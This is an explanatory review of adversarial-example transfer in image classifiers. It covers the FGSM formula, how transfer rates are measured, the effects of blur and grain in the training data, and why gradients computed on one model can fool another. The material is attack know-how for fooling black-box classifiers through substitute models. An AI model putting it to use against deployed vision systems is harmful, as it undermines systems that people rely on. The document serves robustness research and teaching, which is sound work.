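# Transfer of FGSM adversarial examples between models trained on different image distributions: the effects of dataset similarity, blur and grain

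## What FGSM does and what it means for an attack to transfer

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) slightly alters an image so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, puts it in the wrong one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In their best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small to see. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly and that a classifier then gets wrong.

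Running FGSM requires access to a classifier's inner workings, which an outsider rarely has. An outsider can often attack the classifier anyway because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one classifier frequently fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this happens even when the two classifiers have different designs and learned from training sets with no image in common. Less is known about transfer when the training images also differ in kind, such as other breeds of dog, other objects, or blurrier or grainier photographs. In a Delft bachelor's thesis, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks using Substitute models*, Vigilanza Lorenzo (2022) found only one earlier attack that used similar but separate data, a small experiment with handwritten digits.

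### From pixels to a gradient

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, is 32 pixels on a side, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The classifier uses these numbers to compute one score per class, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Its answer is the class with the highest probability.

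The loss is a single number that measures how wrong that answer is. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, and *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) also uses this loss. The loss is about 0.1 when the true class gets a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when it gets 0.1.

A training algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each of the classifier's weights moved a little, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss would change if each pixel value moved a little. The resulting slopes, one per pixel value, form the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Brightening a value with a positive slope, or darkening one with a negative slope, makes the classifier more wrong.

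### The formula

FGSM uses the gradient once:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its true label, θ the weights of the classifier and J the loss. The gradient, ∇ₓ J, is a list of 3,072 slopes for a CIFAR-10 image. The sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1 according to its direction, or with 0 in the rare case that the slope is exactly zero. Multiplying by ε, the perturbation size, makes every change equally large. In practice, a final step clips any value outside the valid brightness range. The attack requires one backward pass through the network, an operation that training repeats millions of times.

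Throwing away the sizes looks wasteful, but it follows from the limit on the attacker. Suppose that no pixel value may change by more than ε, and that close to x the loss behaves like a straight slope. Changing value i by an amount ηᵢ then raises the loss by ηᵢ times its slope gᵢ. The best the attacker can do is spend the full allowance on every value, always in the uphill direction, for a total gain of ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. (With a limit on the total squared change instead, the best step would be proportional to the gradient itself, and the sign function would disappear.)

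Comparing results across papers by ε alone is risky, because its meaning depends on the pixel scale. On the 0 to 1 scale, 8/255 is about 0.03, or 3% of the range from black to white. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments at or below 16/255 because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is about 64/255 and plainly visible. They defended the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and that people still read the altered digits easily. Their 0.1 for CIFAR-10 applies to images they had already rescaled, so it is not a tenth of the brightness range.

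### Why a small step can be enough

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose that it multiplies each of the 3,072 input values by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01. To push a cat towards "dog", FGSM lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All 3,072 changes then pull the same way, and Goodfellow and colleagues give the total shift as ε times the mean weight size times the number of inputs:

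(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

No value has changed by more than 3% of its range, but a cat image that scored +0.5 now scores −0.46, and the model classifies it as a dog. A cat image that scored +3 drops only to about +2.04 and is still classified as a cat, so FGSM can fail even here.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each value were equally likely to go up or down by 8/255, the contributions would mostly cancel. With every weight 0.01 in size, the typical shift would be about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the shift from FGSM. The attack works because the signs of its changes match the signs of the weights. Its effect also grows with the size of the image, because extra pixels add to the total shift while the limit on each pixel stays the same.

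For logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes, the change FGSM makes is as damaging as any the limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images at ε = 0.25.

But the loss of a deep network curves, so its slope at x is a reliable guide only near x. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of local linearity by following the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. This line crossed many linear pieces of the network, more densely than lines in random directions did. The arithmetic above therefore shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not predict how often FGSM will succeed against a deep network. Kurakin and colleagues measured FGSM's effect on Inception v3, a network trained on the large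 ImageNet photograph collection, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy at ε = 2/255, and accuracy then barely changed until ε passed 32/255.

### One step or many

Iterative attacks such as I-FGSM and PGD take many small gradient steps and recompute the gradient after each one. They also clip the image after each step so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε.

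The difference has a large effect on transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial examples on one network, ResNet-50, and tested them on others, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images at ε = 16/255. FGSM examples fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time, and ten-step I-FGSM examples fooled it 99.6% of the time. On VGG-16, which has a different design, FGSM did better, with a success rate of 54.6% compared with 36.5% for I-FGSM. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, raised the iterative attack's success rate on VGG-16 to 57.9%. A transfer result for one attack therefore does not reliably predict the result for another, even when the networks, images and ε are the same.

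### Source, target and what counts as success

The source model, also called the surrogate or substitute, is the one whose gradients the attacker uses. The target model is the one on which the attacker tries the finished image. When source and target are the same model, the attack is white-box, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines as an attack with full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the target works but may be able to send it images and see its outputs. A transfer attack is white-box on the source and black-box on the target.

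NIST also describes gray-box attacks, which fall between white-box and black-box attacks. They often assume that the attacker has data from the same distribution as the target's training data. Much of the research on transfer relies on this assumption without stating it, by training all models on the same dataset, such as ImageNet or CIFAR-10. A real attacker may not have such data.

Transfer also depends on how the attacker obtains the source model. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes two methods. The attacker can train a model on his own data, in which case he "relies somewhat on luck", or he can send images to the target, record its outputs, and train a model to imitate them. Imitation makes the source more like the target whatever images the attacker started with, so experiments that use it are a poor test of how the training images themselves affect transfer.

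An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, and a targeted attack only if it gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. The formula above is untargeted because it raises the loss for the true label without specifying which other label should win. A targeted version replaces y with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. If there are only two classes, such as cat and dog, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong answer. They differ much more on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Kurakin and colleagues wrote that untargeted attacks there can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

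### Four ways for training images to differ

Two surveys classify kinds of transfer, but neither accounts for how much the training datasets differ. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) distinguishes transfer across models, across tasks and across datasets, where "across datasets" covers any two models trained on different datasets. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) ranks transfer by difficulty and puts transfer between models with the same architecture but different training data at the easy end. Under both schemes, two random halves of one photo collection count as different data, just as X-rays and holiday photos do. It helps to separate four cases.

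The two training sets may contain different images of the same classes, drawn from the same population. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* illustrates this with two logistic regressions, each trained on its own subset of handwritten 3s and 7s. The two models end up with similar weights and therefore similar adversarial examples.

Two training sets may share class labels but contain different subtypes within each class. Vigilanza Lorenzo tested this with the Oxford-IIIT Pets collection, which has 7,349 pictures of cats and dogs in 37 breeds. Every model was trained to classify images as "cat" or "dog". In one condition the source and target models trained on the same images, in another their training sets had ten breeds in common, and in the last each training set had 18 breeds that were absent from the other. All the networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so this separation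 of breeds applies only to the final stage of training.

The two models may learn different classes, such as animals and traffic signs, or different domains, such as photographs and drawings. Wang and colleagues use "cross-domain transfer" for the case where both task and meaning shift, and consider it the hardest. Success is also harder to define here, because FGSM needs a label y from the source model's classes, and a source trained only on traffic signs has no label for a cat.

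Lastly, two models may learn from versions of the same labelled images that look different, as when one trains on sharp photographs and the other on blurred or grainy copies. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) used this kind of design, with one network trained on the original MNIST digits and 14 others on transformed copies. Its transformations were reversible, so each copy kept all the information in the original, whereas blur and grain remove some of it.

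Real datasets usually mix these cases. CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to ImageNet size show different objects from those in ImageNet and are also much blurrier. An experiment that swaps one dataset for the other can't separate the effects of these two differences.

### Blur, grain and spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies from place to place in an image. Suppose a black-and-white photograph shows a tabby cat in front of a plain wall that fades slowly from light on the left to dark on the right. The stripes on the cat's flank alternate every dozen pixels or so, and its whiskers are bright lines one pixel wide. The wall has a low spatial frequency, the stripes have a higher one, and the whiskers have the highest.

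Blur replaces each pixel with an average of itself and its neighbours, which weakens high spatial frequencies and largely preserves low ones. The whiskers disappear first, because averaging a thin bright line with the dark fur around it leaves almost no trace of the line. A stronger blur merges the stripes into grey. The wall hardly changes, because its neighbouring pixels are already similar. For example, if each pixel is averaged with the next, a row that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 becomes a flat 0.5, while a row that climbs by 0.01 per pixel keeps its slope.

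Grain is random variation from pixel to pixel, like the speckle in a photograph taken in poor light. Experiments usually model it by adding an independent random number to every pixel, and state its strength as a standard deviation. This is a simplification, because the grain of real film forms clumps. The speckle is obvious on the wall and makes the cat's whiskers harder to pick out. Unlike blur, which removes fine detail, grain hides it under unrelated variation. An FGSM perturbation can look like grain, but its signs come from the gradient rather than from chance, and the linear example shows how much difference this makes.

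Blur and grain can alter either the images a model is trained on or the adversarial image on its way to the target. Kurakin and colleagues studied the second case by printing adversarial images and photographing the prints with a phone, which degraded the classifier's input but left the classifier unchanged. This tests whether a perturbation survives, and the result may differ from that of training a second classifier on poor photographs.

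### The question, stated exactly

An experiment on transfer between image distributions must specify which images train the source model, which train the target model, and which the attacker alters. Vigilanza Lorenzo drew his 200 test images at random from all 37 breeds. In his condition with no shared breeds, an attacked cat image could therefore show a breed that only the source had trained on, one that only the target had trained on, or the one breed that neither had trained on.

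The attacker uses the source's gradient to compute the FGSM version of an image at a stated ε, then gives the result to the target, which was not used to make it. The question is how often the target misclassifies such images, and how that rate changes as the source's training images become less like the target's while the network designs, ε and the attacked images stay the same.

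## How transfer between models is measured

The results of a transfer experiment are given in a table with one row for each source model and one column for each target model. Each cell gives the share of adversarial images made with the source model that the target model misclassifies. This share depends on which images the experimenter attacks and which of those are included when calculating it.

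### The experiment, step by step

Suppose two photo collections use the same ten class labels, but the photographs in the second are grainier. The experimenter first trains at least two networks on each collection, starting from different random weights and keeping the network design, the number of training images and the length of training the same. The transfer rate between networks trained on the same collection is the baseline. Without it, the experimenter could not tell whether a transfer rate of 35% between the two collections was a steep fall from 70% or no fall at all.

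The experimenter then picks test images that no network saw in training and records every network's answers on the unaltered images. With one network as the source, the experimenter alters the images using FGSM at a stated ε and gives the same altered images to every network, including the source. Repeating this with each network as the source fills the table row by row.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, filled such a table for four networks that had all learned from ImageNet. They ran FGSM at ε = 16/255 on 1,000 test images. Two of the networks were runs of the same design, Inception v3, with different random starting weights and a different order of training images. The third was Inception v3 with ELU in place of its usual activation function, the simple formula that each unit applies to its input. The fourth was the newer Inception v4.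 The transfer rates, in per cent, were:

| Source | Target: v3, run 1 | Target: v3, run 2 | Target: v3 with ELU | Target: v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v3, run 1 | 100 | 56 | 58 | 47 |
| v3, run 2 | 58 | 100 | 59 | 51 |
| v3 with ELU | 56 | 58 | 100 | 52 |
| v4 | 50 | 54 | 52 | 100 |

The diagonal is 100 by definition, because this measure counts only images that fooled the source model. The baseline is the transfer rate between the two runs of Inception v3, which was 56% in one direction and 58% in the other. Although the two networks had the same design and training images, more than two in five attacks that fooled one failed on the other.

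### Whose images to attack

Test images normally come from the dataset the models were trained on, so when different models were trained on different datasets, the experimenter has to choose where to take them from.

If the images come from the source model's distribution, the source classifies them well and FGSM starts from a sensible gradient. The target model was trained on different images, so it may misclassify many of these even when they are unaltered, and it may classify others correctly by such a small margin that almost any change would cause an error. Both effects raise the target's error rate for reasons that have little to do with the source's gradient.

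Using images from the target's distribution makes the experiment closer to a real attack, because an attacker has to submit the kind of image that the target normally handles. However, the gradient then comes from a source model that was not trained on such images. FGSM still runs, since the formula needs only the image and its true label, but the source may misclassify the image even before it is perturbed, and some measures of transfer exclude images for that reason.

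When a test set mixes images from the source's and target's distributions, the measured error rate depends on the proportions. Suppose a target misclassifies 50% of attacked images from the source's distribution and 20% of those from its own. An even mixture gives 35%, and a mixture with three quarters from the source's distribution gives 42.5%, although neither model has changed. Vigilanza Lorenzo's cats-and-dogs test set was a mixture of this kind. Reporting the two groups separately is better and takes no extra computing, because the experimenter already has the target's prediction for every image.

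The choice is easier for blur and grain because a sharp photograph and its blurred or grainy copy show the same object and have the same label. The experimenter can attack both versions and compare the results image by image.

### Four measures on the same 1,000 images

Suppose that the experimenter attacks 1,000 images. The target classifies 800 of them correctly before the attack and 560 after it. These totals hide movement in both directions:

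| | Right after attack | Wrong after attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before attack | 520 | 280 | 800 |
| Wrong before attack | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

The 40 corrections can occur because FGSM is designed to raise the source model's loss, not the target's. The perturbation can happen to move an image that the target narrowly misclassified to the correct side of the target's decision boundary.

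The simplest measure is the error rate, the share of all attacked images that the target gets wrong (440 / 1,000 = 44%). It fits the case of an attacker who sends every image he has. But the target already got 160 of those 440 images wrong before the attack, so an inaccurate target will have a high error rate even if the attack has no effect. Wang, Ge and colleagues use this measure in their 2026 benchmark. One of their targets was adversarially trained, meaning that it was trained on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. It misclassified 40.0% of FGSM images, 39.7% of I-FGSM images and 40.6% of images from the momentum attack, whereas the error rates for the same three attacks on VGG-16 differed by more than 20 percentage points. The most likely explanation for the similar rates is that the adversarially trained network would have got most of those images wrong without any attack.

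The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, here 80% − 56% = 24 percentage points. This subtracts the errors the target already made on clean images, but it also lets the 40 accidental corrections offset some of the new errors. The drop can't exceed the target's clean accuracy, so a target that is right on only 30% of clean images can lose at most 30 points.

The success rate among initially correct images counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, which gives 280 / 800 = 35%. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses this measure. It is the fairest of the four for comparing targets with different clean accuracy, although each target then has its own set of initially correct images. Keeping only the images that every model classifies correctly fixes this, but it can discard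 many images. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), only 327 of 1,000 images were classified correctly by all 18 ImageNet networks, and these are presumably the easier ones.

The last measure is the transfer rate that Kurakin and colleagues used in the table above. It is the fraction of images that the target gets wrong, counting only those that the source classifies correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack. Suppose the source and target classify the same 800 clean images correctly. FGSM fools the source on 700 of them, and 270 of those 700 also fool the target, so the rate is 270 / 700 = 38.6%. (The other 10 of the target's 280 new errors are on images where the attack failed against the source.) This measure applies to an attacker who first tests each image on their own model and sends only those that fool it.

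Kurakin and colleagues' ratio can include images that the target already misclassified before the attack. This makes no difference in the example, but models trained on different images will not usually be right on exactly the same pictures. Suppose that the source is also right on 100 of the 200 images that the target got wrong. If FGSM fools the source on 90 of these and the target is still wrong on 75 of the 90, the ratio rises to (270 + 75) / (700 + 90) = 43.7%, even though the attack has caused no extra errors in the target. For models trained on different datasets, the ratio can therefore count errors that the target already made on unfamiliar images as transfer.

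### The noise control

Some images change class under almost any disturbance. To find out how many, the experimenter can add noise of exactly the same size as the FGSM perturbation, with the signs chosen at random:

x_noise = x + ε · sign(n)

Here n is a list of independent random numbers, one per pixel value, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Kurakin and colleagues give this formula, but they used the noisy images to train networks, not to check transfer.

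Suppose that noise makes the target model misclassify 60 of the 800 images it originally classified correctly, or 7.5%. The FGSM success rate of 35% (280 errors) is then 27.5 percentage points higher than the rate for noise. At least 220 of the FGSM errors are on images that the target still classified correctly under noise, because the two sets of errors can share at most 60 images. If noise had caused 250 errors instead, most of the 35% would have been due to ordinary image damage, and the source model's gradient would have added little.

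The control is especially important when the targets differ in how well they cope with noise, as a network trained on grainy photographs and one trained on clean photographs probably do. Suppose that FGSM success falls from 35% on the clean-trained target to 30% on the grain-trained one, while the noise rate falls from 7.5% to 2.5%. The attack has lost five points, but its margin over noise is 27.5 points in both cases. (Subtracting one rate from the other is only a rough correction, because the two kinds of damage need not simply add up.)

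In *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, Lindqvist (2021) describes how setting ε on the wrong scale produced a meaningless transfer rate. She ran PGD with ε = 8 on an Inception v3 network that takes pixel values from −1 to 1. Because ε was larger than the whole pixel range, it did not constrain the attack, which turned the photographs into pure noise. By Kurakin and colleagues' ratio, these images transferred to VGG-19 and ResNet-50 100% of the time. After she rescaled ε to match 8/255, the rates were 19% and 14%. The same mistake is just as easy to make with FGSM.

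### What else can move the number

Some networks are easier to fool than others, whichever model is used to make the adversarial examples. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, FGSM images made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 more often than they fooled ResNet-50 itself. Similarity to the source model cannot explain this, because VGG-16 differs from ResNet-50 and was still fooled more often.

Training images also affect how easily a network is fooled, as Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) showed in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*. They ran FGSM on each network directly, so their results are white-box and involve no transfer. They trained three network designs on MNIST digits, on CIFAR-10 photographs and on blends of the two, in which a digit and a photograph each contributed half of every pixel. For each combination they trained 20 networks, using the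 same 20 sets of starting weights for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and attacked them at nine values of ε from 0 to 0.3. They then reduced each network's accuracy curve, f(ε), to one number:

R = 1 / (0.3 · f(0)) × ∫ f(ε) dε, taken from ε = 0 to ε = 0.3

R is the network's average accuracy over the whole range of ε, divided by its clean accuracy. A value of 1 means the attack had no effect, and a value near 0 means the network got almost everything wrong. Fully trained ResNet-50 networks averaged 0.57 on MNIST and 0.14 on CIFAR-10. R depended on the task as well as the images. On the blended pictures, ResNet-50 scored 0.30 when trained to name the digit and 0.08 when trained to name the object.

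When an experimenter switches to a target trained on different images, transfer may therefore fall only because the new target is harder to fool. To compare targets that differ in robustness, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, propose dividing the transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack run directly on the target. In their results for adversarially trained networks, PGD images made on a ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255 fooled a ViT-B 8.4% of the time and a ConvNeXt-B 1.4% of the time, a sixfold difference. PGD run directly on these two targets succeeded 42.0% and 14.2% of the time. After division, the rates are 20% and about 10%, a twofold difference, so most of the original gap arose because the ViT-B was easier to fool.

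When the source and target models expect different image sizes, resizing the adversarial image usually averages neighbouring pixels and so damages the perturbation. Su and colleagues found that resizing can reduce transfer significantly. They instead cropped the image when the target needed a smaller one and added a white border when it needed a larger one. Both methods leave the remaining perturbation intact, but they can affect clean accuracy, so the clean images need the same treatment. Using networks that all take the same image size avoids the problem.

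When two models use different labels, it is unclear what counts as an error. Confusing a husky with a malamute is an error for a network with a class for each breed, but not for one with a single "dog" class. Merging detailed classes into broad ones therefore lowers the measured transfer rate. The number of classes also determines chance accuracy, which is 50% for two equally common classes and 10% for ten. Kunhardt and colleagues warn that R would be misleading when the number of classes differs, because dividing by clean accuracy does not remove the difference in chance accuracy.

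Shared pretraining can hide the effect of the datasets. If both networks start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, as Vigilanza Lorenzo's did, they have much in common before they are trained on the datasets being compared. Mamede and colleagues found that shared pretraining was associated with higher transfer between deepfake detectors, though they used attacks other than FGSM. Training from scratch removes this source of similarity but requires more images and computing time.

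Results from a single training run are also weak evidence. With 800 images, a success rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way, but that margin accounts only for the random choice of images and leaves out differences between training runs. Across the 20 CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 networks that Kunhardt and colleagues trained, R had a mean of 0.139 and a standard deviation of 0.038, more than a quarter of the mean. R also depended on when they measured it, since its mean was 0.076 after 100 passes through the training images and nearly doubled over the last 25.

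Transfer between two models can differ by direction. Su and colleagues found that I-FGSM examples made on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG-16. Under every attack they tried, examples made on the study's two VGG networks transferred unusually well. Most measures of distance between datasets are symmetric, so they cannot explain a difference between directions on their own. Researchers who test only one direction may attribute to dataset similarity an effect that comes from one network.

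### The choice of attack changes the answer

Kurakin and colleagues also tested two iterative attacks on their four Inception networks. I-FGSM took 20 steps of 1/255 each. The other attack used the same number and size of steps, but moved towards the class to which the source network assigned the lowest probability. Both caused more errors on the source network than FGSM did, but transferred less well. Between different networks, the transfer rate was 47% to 59% for FGSM, 30% to 46% for I-FGSM and 9% to 15% for the least-likely-class attack.

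The size of FGSM's lead over I-FGSM depends on the measure. Across the 12 pairs, it was 10 to 21 points by transfer ratio but only 1 to 10 points by plain error rate. Part of the reason is that I-FGSM fooled the source on more images, which gives it a larger denominator, so the same number of transferred images produces a lower ratio. The definition of a correct answer also matters. If an answer counts as correct when the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes, FGSM's rates fall only to 36% to 51%, but I-FGSM's fall to 10% to 18%. Many I-FGSM images had evidently pushed the true class out of first place on the target, but not out of the top five.

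Su and colleagues found the same ranking across 306 ordered pairs of networks. FGSM transferred best, followed by I-FGSM and then by EAD-L1 and C&W, two attacks that look for the smallest change that works. These rates include images on which the attack failed against its own source, so FGSM's lead does not depend on the denominator Kurakin and colleagues chose. For I-FGSM, fewer steps usually meant better transfer. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion that iterative attacks overfit to the source's weights, though they did not test it.

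The 2016 advice to use one-step attacks against unknown models is out of date. Later evaluations confirm that FGSM transfers better than plain I-FGSM, but other attacks transfer better than both. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, FGSM caused more errors than I-FGSM on all 12 networks and defences other than the source. The average error rate over all 13 systems, including the source, was 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised its average to 38.3%, and several newer gradient-based attacks exceeded 50%.

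FGSM is still useful for studying how training images affect transfer. It uses a single gradient, taken at the original image, so its success on the target model depends fairly directly on gradient alignment, or how well the two models' gradients agree at that image. Stronger attacks add other techniques, and an experimenter then has to separate their effects from those of the training data.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues criticize the common practice of running untargeted attacks at ε = 16/255 from a single source model, typically an ordinary ResNet-50. They argue that high success rates at this perturbation size may reflect general damage to the image rather than a weakness that the models share. They tested PGD and six newer attacks, but not FGSM, on 500 images that all the compared models classified correctly. The best attack's average transfer rate fell from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at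 4/255. The source model had an even larger effect, since at 16/255, PGD images made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other networks 6.2% of the time on average, while those made on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled them 78.5% of the time.

The fall at smaller ε is weak evidence for their explanation, because genuine transfer also depends on ε. Kurakin and colleagues found that doubling ε from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the number of transferred images by more than 20%, while the number that fooled the source rose by less than 1%. The 6.2% figure is also evidence that general damage is not the full explanation, since those images had the same limit of 16/255 and the other networks classified nearly all of them correctly. The dependence on the source is much harder to dismiss. A transfer rate measured from one source at one ε is specific to that source and ε, and may be a poor guide to the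 target or the training data. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) recommends testing a target with several sources, some that respond to images much as the target does and some that respond differently, but reports no experiments with this method.

### A small design that would answer the question

A modest experiment could measure how FGSM transfer changes as training sets become less similar. It needs two photo collections with the same ten labels, the same image size and the same number of images per class. The experimenter makes five versions of each collection (the original, two levels of blur and two levels of grain), which gives ten training sets. The experimenter then trains five networks of the same design from scratch on each set, using different random seeds, for a total of 50 networks. More seeds would be better, since Kunhardt and colleagues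 used 20, but five are enough to show whether the seed matters more than the images.

The experimenter holds back 1,000 original photographs from each collection for the attack, then uses every network to make adversarial versions of all 2,000 at ε = 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. This produces 400,000 adversarial images. Every network is also a target for all the others, so the table covers transfer in both directions. Testing every adversarial image on every network takes 20 million classifications, which is manageable for small images, and FGSM needs only one backward pass per image. Random-sign noise at the same four sizes adds 400,000 classifications. Networks trained on blurred or grainy pictures may do badly on the originals, so the experimenter should then repeat the test with blurred and grainy copies of the same 2,000 photographs.

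The comparison should use only pairs of networks with different seeds. If the five seeds give the same five sets of starting weights for every training set, two networks with the same seed may resemble each other for that reason alone. Excluding such pairs leaves 2,000 ordered pairs, or 20 for each combination of source and target training set. These 20 are not independent, because every network appears in several of them. Mamede and colleagues therefore removed one network at a time, both as source and as target, and recalculated the result to see how much it changed. They also compared pairs that differed in only one respect, to separate the effect of blur from the effect of changing the collection.

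For every pair, the experimenter would report the success rate among images that were initially classified correctly, the noise rate on the same images, the target's clean accuracy, and the success rate of FGSM run directly on the target. Publishing the raw counts would let readers calculate the other measures.

The baseline is the transfer success rate between models trained on the same dataset. Suppose this rate is 50% at a perturbation size of 8/255, and that it falls to 40% when one model in the pair was trained on mildly blurred images and to 25% when one was trained on strongly blurred images. If success falls in both directions, while the noise rate and the success of direct attacks barely change, the difference in training images is the best explanation. If success falls only when the blur-trained model is the target, and direct attacks on that model weaken by a similar proportion,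 training on blurred images has made it harder to fool in general. If success falls only when the blur-trained model is the source, its gradients work less well on other models.

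## Why a perturbation made on one model can fool another

FGSM computes its perturbation using only the source model, so the perturbation is not guaranteed to harm the target. The harm depends on the gradient of the target's loss at the same image, and for a small step it can be estimated directly from that gradient. It is harder to explain why two separately trained models should have similar gradients. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which lead to different expectations about transfer between models trained on different images.

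### What a borrowed step is worth

Write g_source for the source's gradient at the image x and g_target for the target's. The attacker adds ε · sign(g_source). If the target's loss is close to a straight slope near x, the total rise in that loss is about

ε × [sign(g_source) · g_target]

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Direct FGSM on the target would achieve the largest possible rise, ε × ‖g_target‖₁, where ‖g_target‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. The borrowed step therefore achieves this fraction of the best possible gain:

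a = [sign(g_source) · g_target] / ‖g_target‖₁

An image with only four pixel values is enough to see how this works:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source's slope | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | |
| Sign that FGSM uses | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Target's slope | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | |
| Gain on the target, in units of ε | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
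| Best possible gain, in units of ε | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The step computed on the source model achieves a gain of 0.2 on the target, out of a possible 1.0, although the two models agree on the sign of the slope at three of the four pixels. They disagree at pixel 3, where the target's slope is steepest. The source's slope there is just 0.1, but FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, so it moves pixel 3 as far as the others.

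An attack with an L2 limit, which caps the total squared change, steps along g_source itself. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2019) shows that the gain from this step, as a fraction of the best possible gain, equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here it is about 0.57, so the same two models look much better aligned under an L2 attack than under FGSM.

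### Why weak agreement can be enough

A perturbation that keeps only 20% of its effect on another model can still change that model's prediction, because the full effect can be very large. A direct FGSM attack at 8/255 shifts the score of the linear cat-and-dog model, which has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, by 0.96. If the signs come from another model and match at 60% of the values, the mismatched 40% cancel an equal number of matches, and the remaining 20% shift the score by about 0.19. That shift is about 11 times the typical shift from random signs, and it changes the label from cat to dog for any cat image that scored below 0.19.

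The advantage over random signs grows with the number of pixel values in the image. The shift produced by consistent agreement is proportional to that number, while the shift typically produced by random signs grows only with its square root. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values. If all slopes are equally steep and the signs match at just 51% of the values, a is 0.02 and the shift is nearly eight times what random signs would typically produce.

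A borrowed perturbation can have more effect than noise and still fail to fool the target. As long as the target's loss stays linear, a borrowed step of size ε has the same effect as a direct step of size a × ε. If a direct step of 1/255 is enough to fool the target on some image, a borrowed step of 8/255 will also fool it if a is at least 1/8. Transfer and extreme sensitivity to direct attack therefore tend to go together, because the smaller the direct step needed, the less closely the borrowed signs have to match those of the target's own gradient.

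The weak point is the assumption that the loss changes linearly with the perturbation. According to Demontis and colleagues, this holds for small enough perturbations, and for larger ones only if the model is linear or nearly so. It often fails for deep networks at perturbation sizes of 8/255 or 16/255. FGSM's effect on Inception v3 levelled off after 2/255, which would not have happened if the loss were linear. Raising the loss also doesn't always cause an error. With two classes, the answer flips once the loss passes 0.69, where the true class has a probability of one half, but with a thousand classes the result also depends on which other class gains probability.

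### The target, the source and the angle between them

Demontis and colleagues derived three measurable quantities from this algebra and tested them on classifiers trained to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Each target classifier was trained on 5,900 images, and each source classifier on 5,900 different ones. Their attack was iterative with an L2 limit, so the numbers below are not FGSM results. On these 784-pixel images, an L2 limit of 2 allows about as much total change as FGSM at 18/255.

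The size of the target's gradient sets a ceiling on what any perturbation can do, wherever it came from. Training that penalizes large weights, called regularization, produces smoother models with smaller gradients. A small neural network with this penalty misclassified about 20% of digits under direct attack at a limit of 1, against roughly 32% for the same network without it. (The comparison works only within one type of model. Logistic regression had the largest gradients in the study and was not the easiest to fool.)

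Complexity has the opposite effect in the source. At a limit of 2, images made on a strongly regularized linear support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, produced an average error of 69% across twelve targets, while images made on a weakly regularized version produced 22%. Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference to variance, meaning that a complex model's loss changes a great deal when the model is trained on a fresh sample of the same population, so an iterative attack can settle on a peak that exists only in that model. FGSM doesn't search for peaks, so a complex source would hurt it mainly because the gradient at x depends heavily on chance details of one training run.

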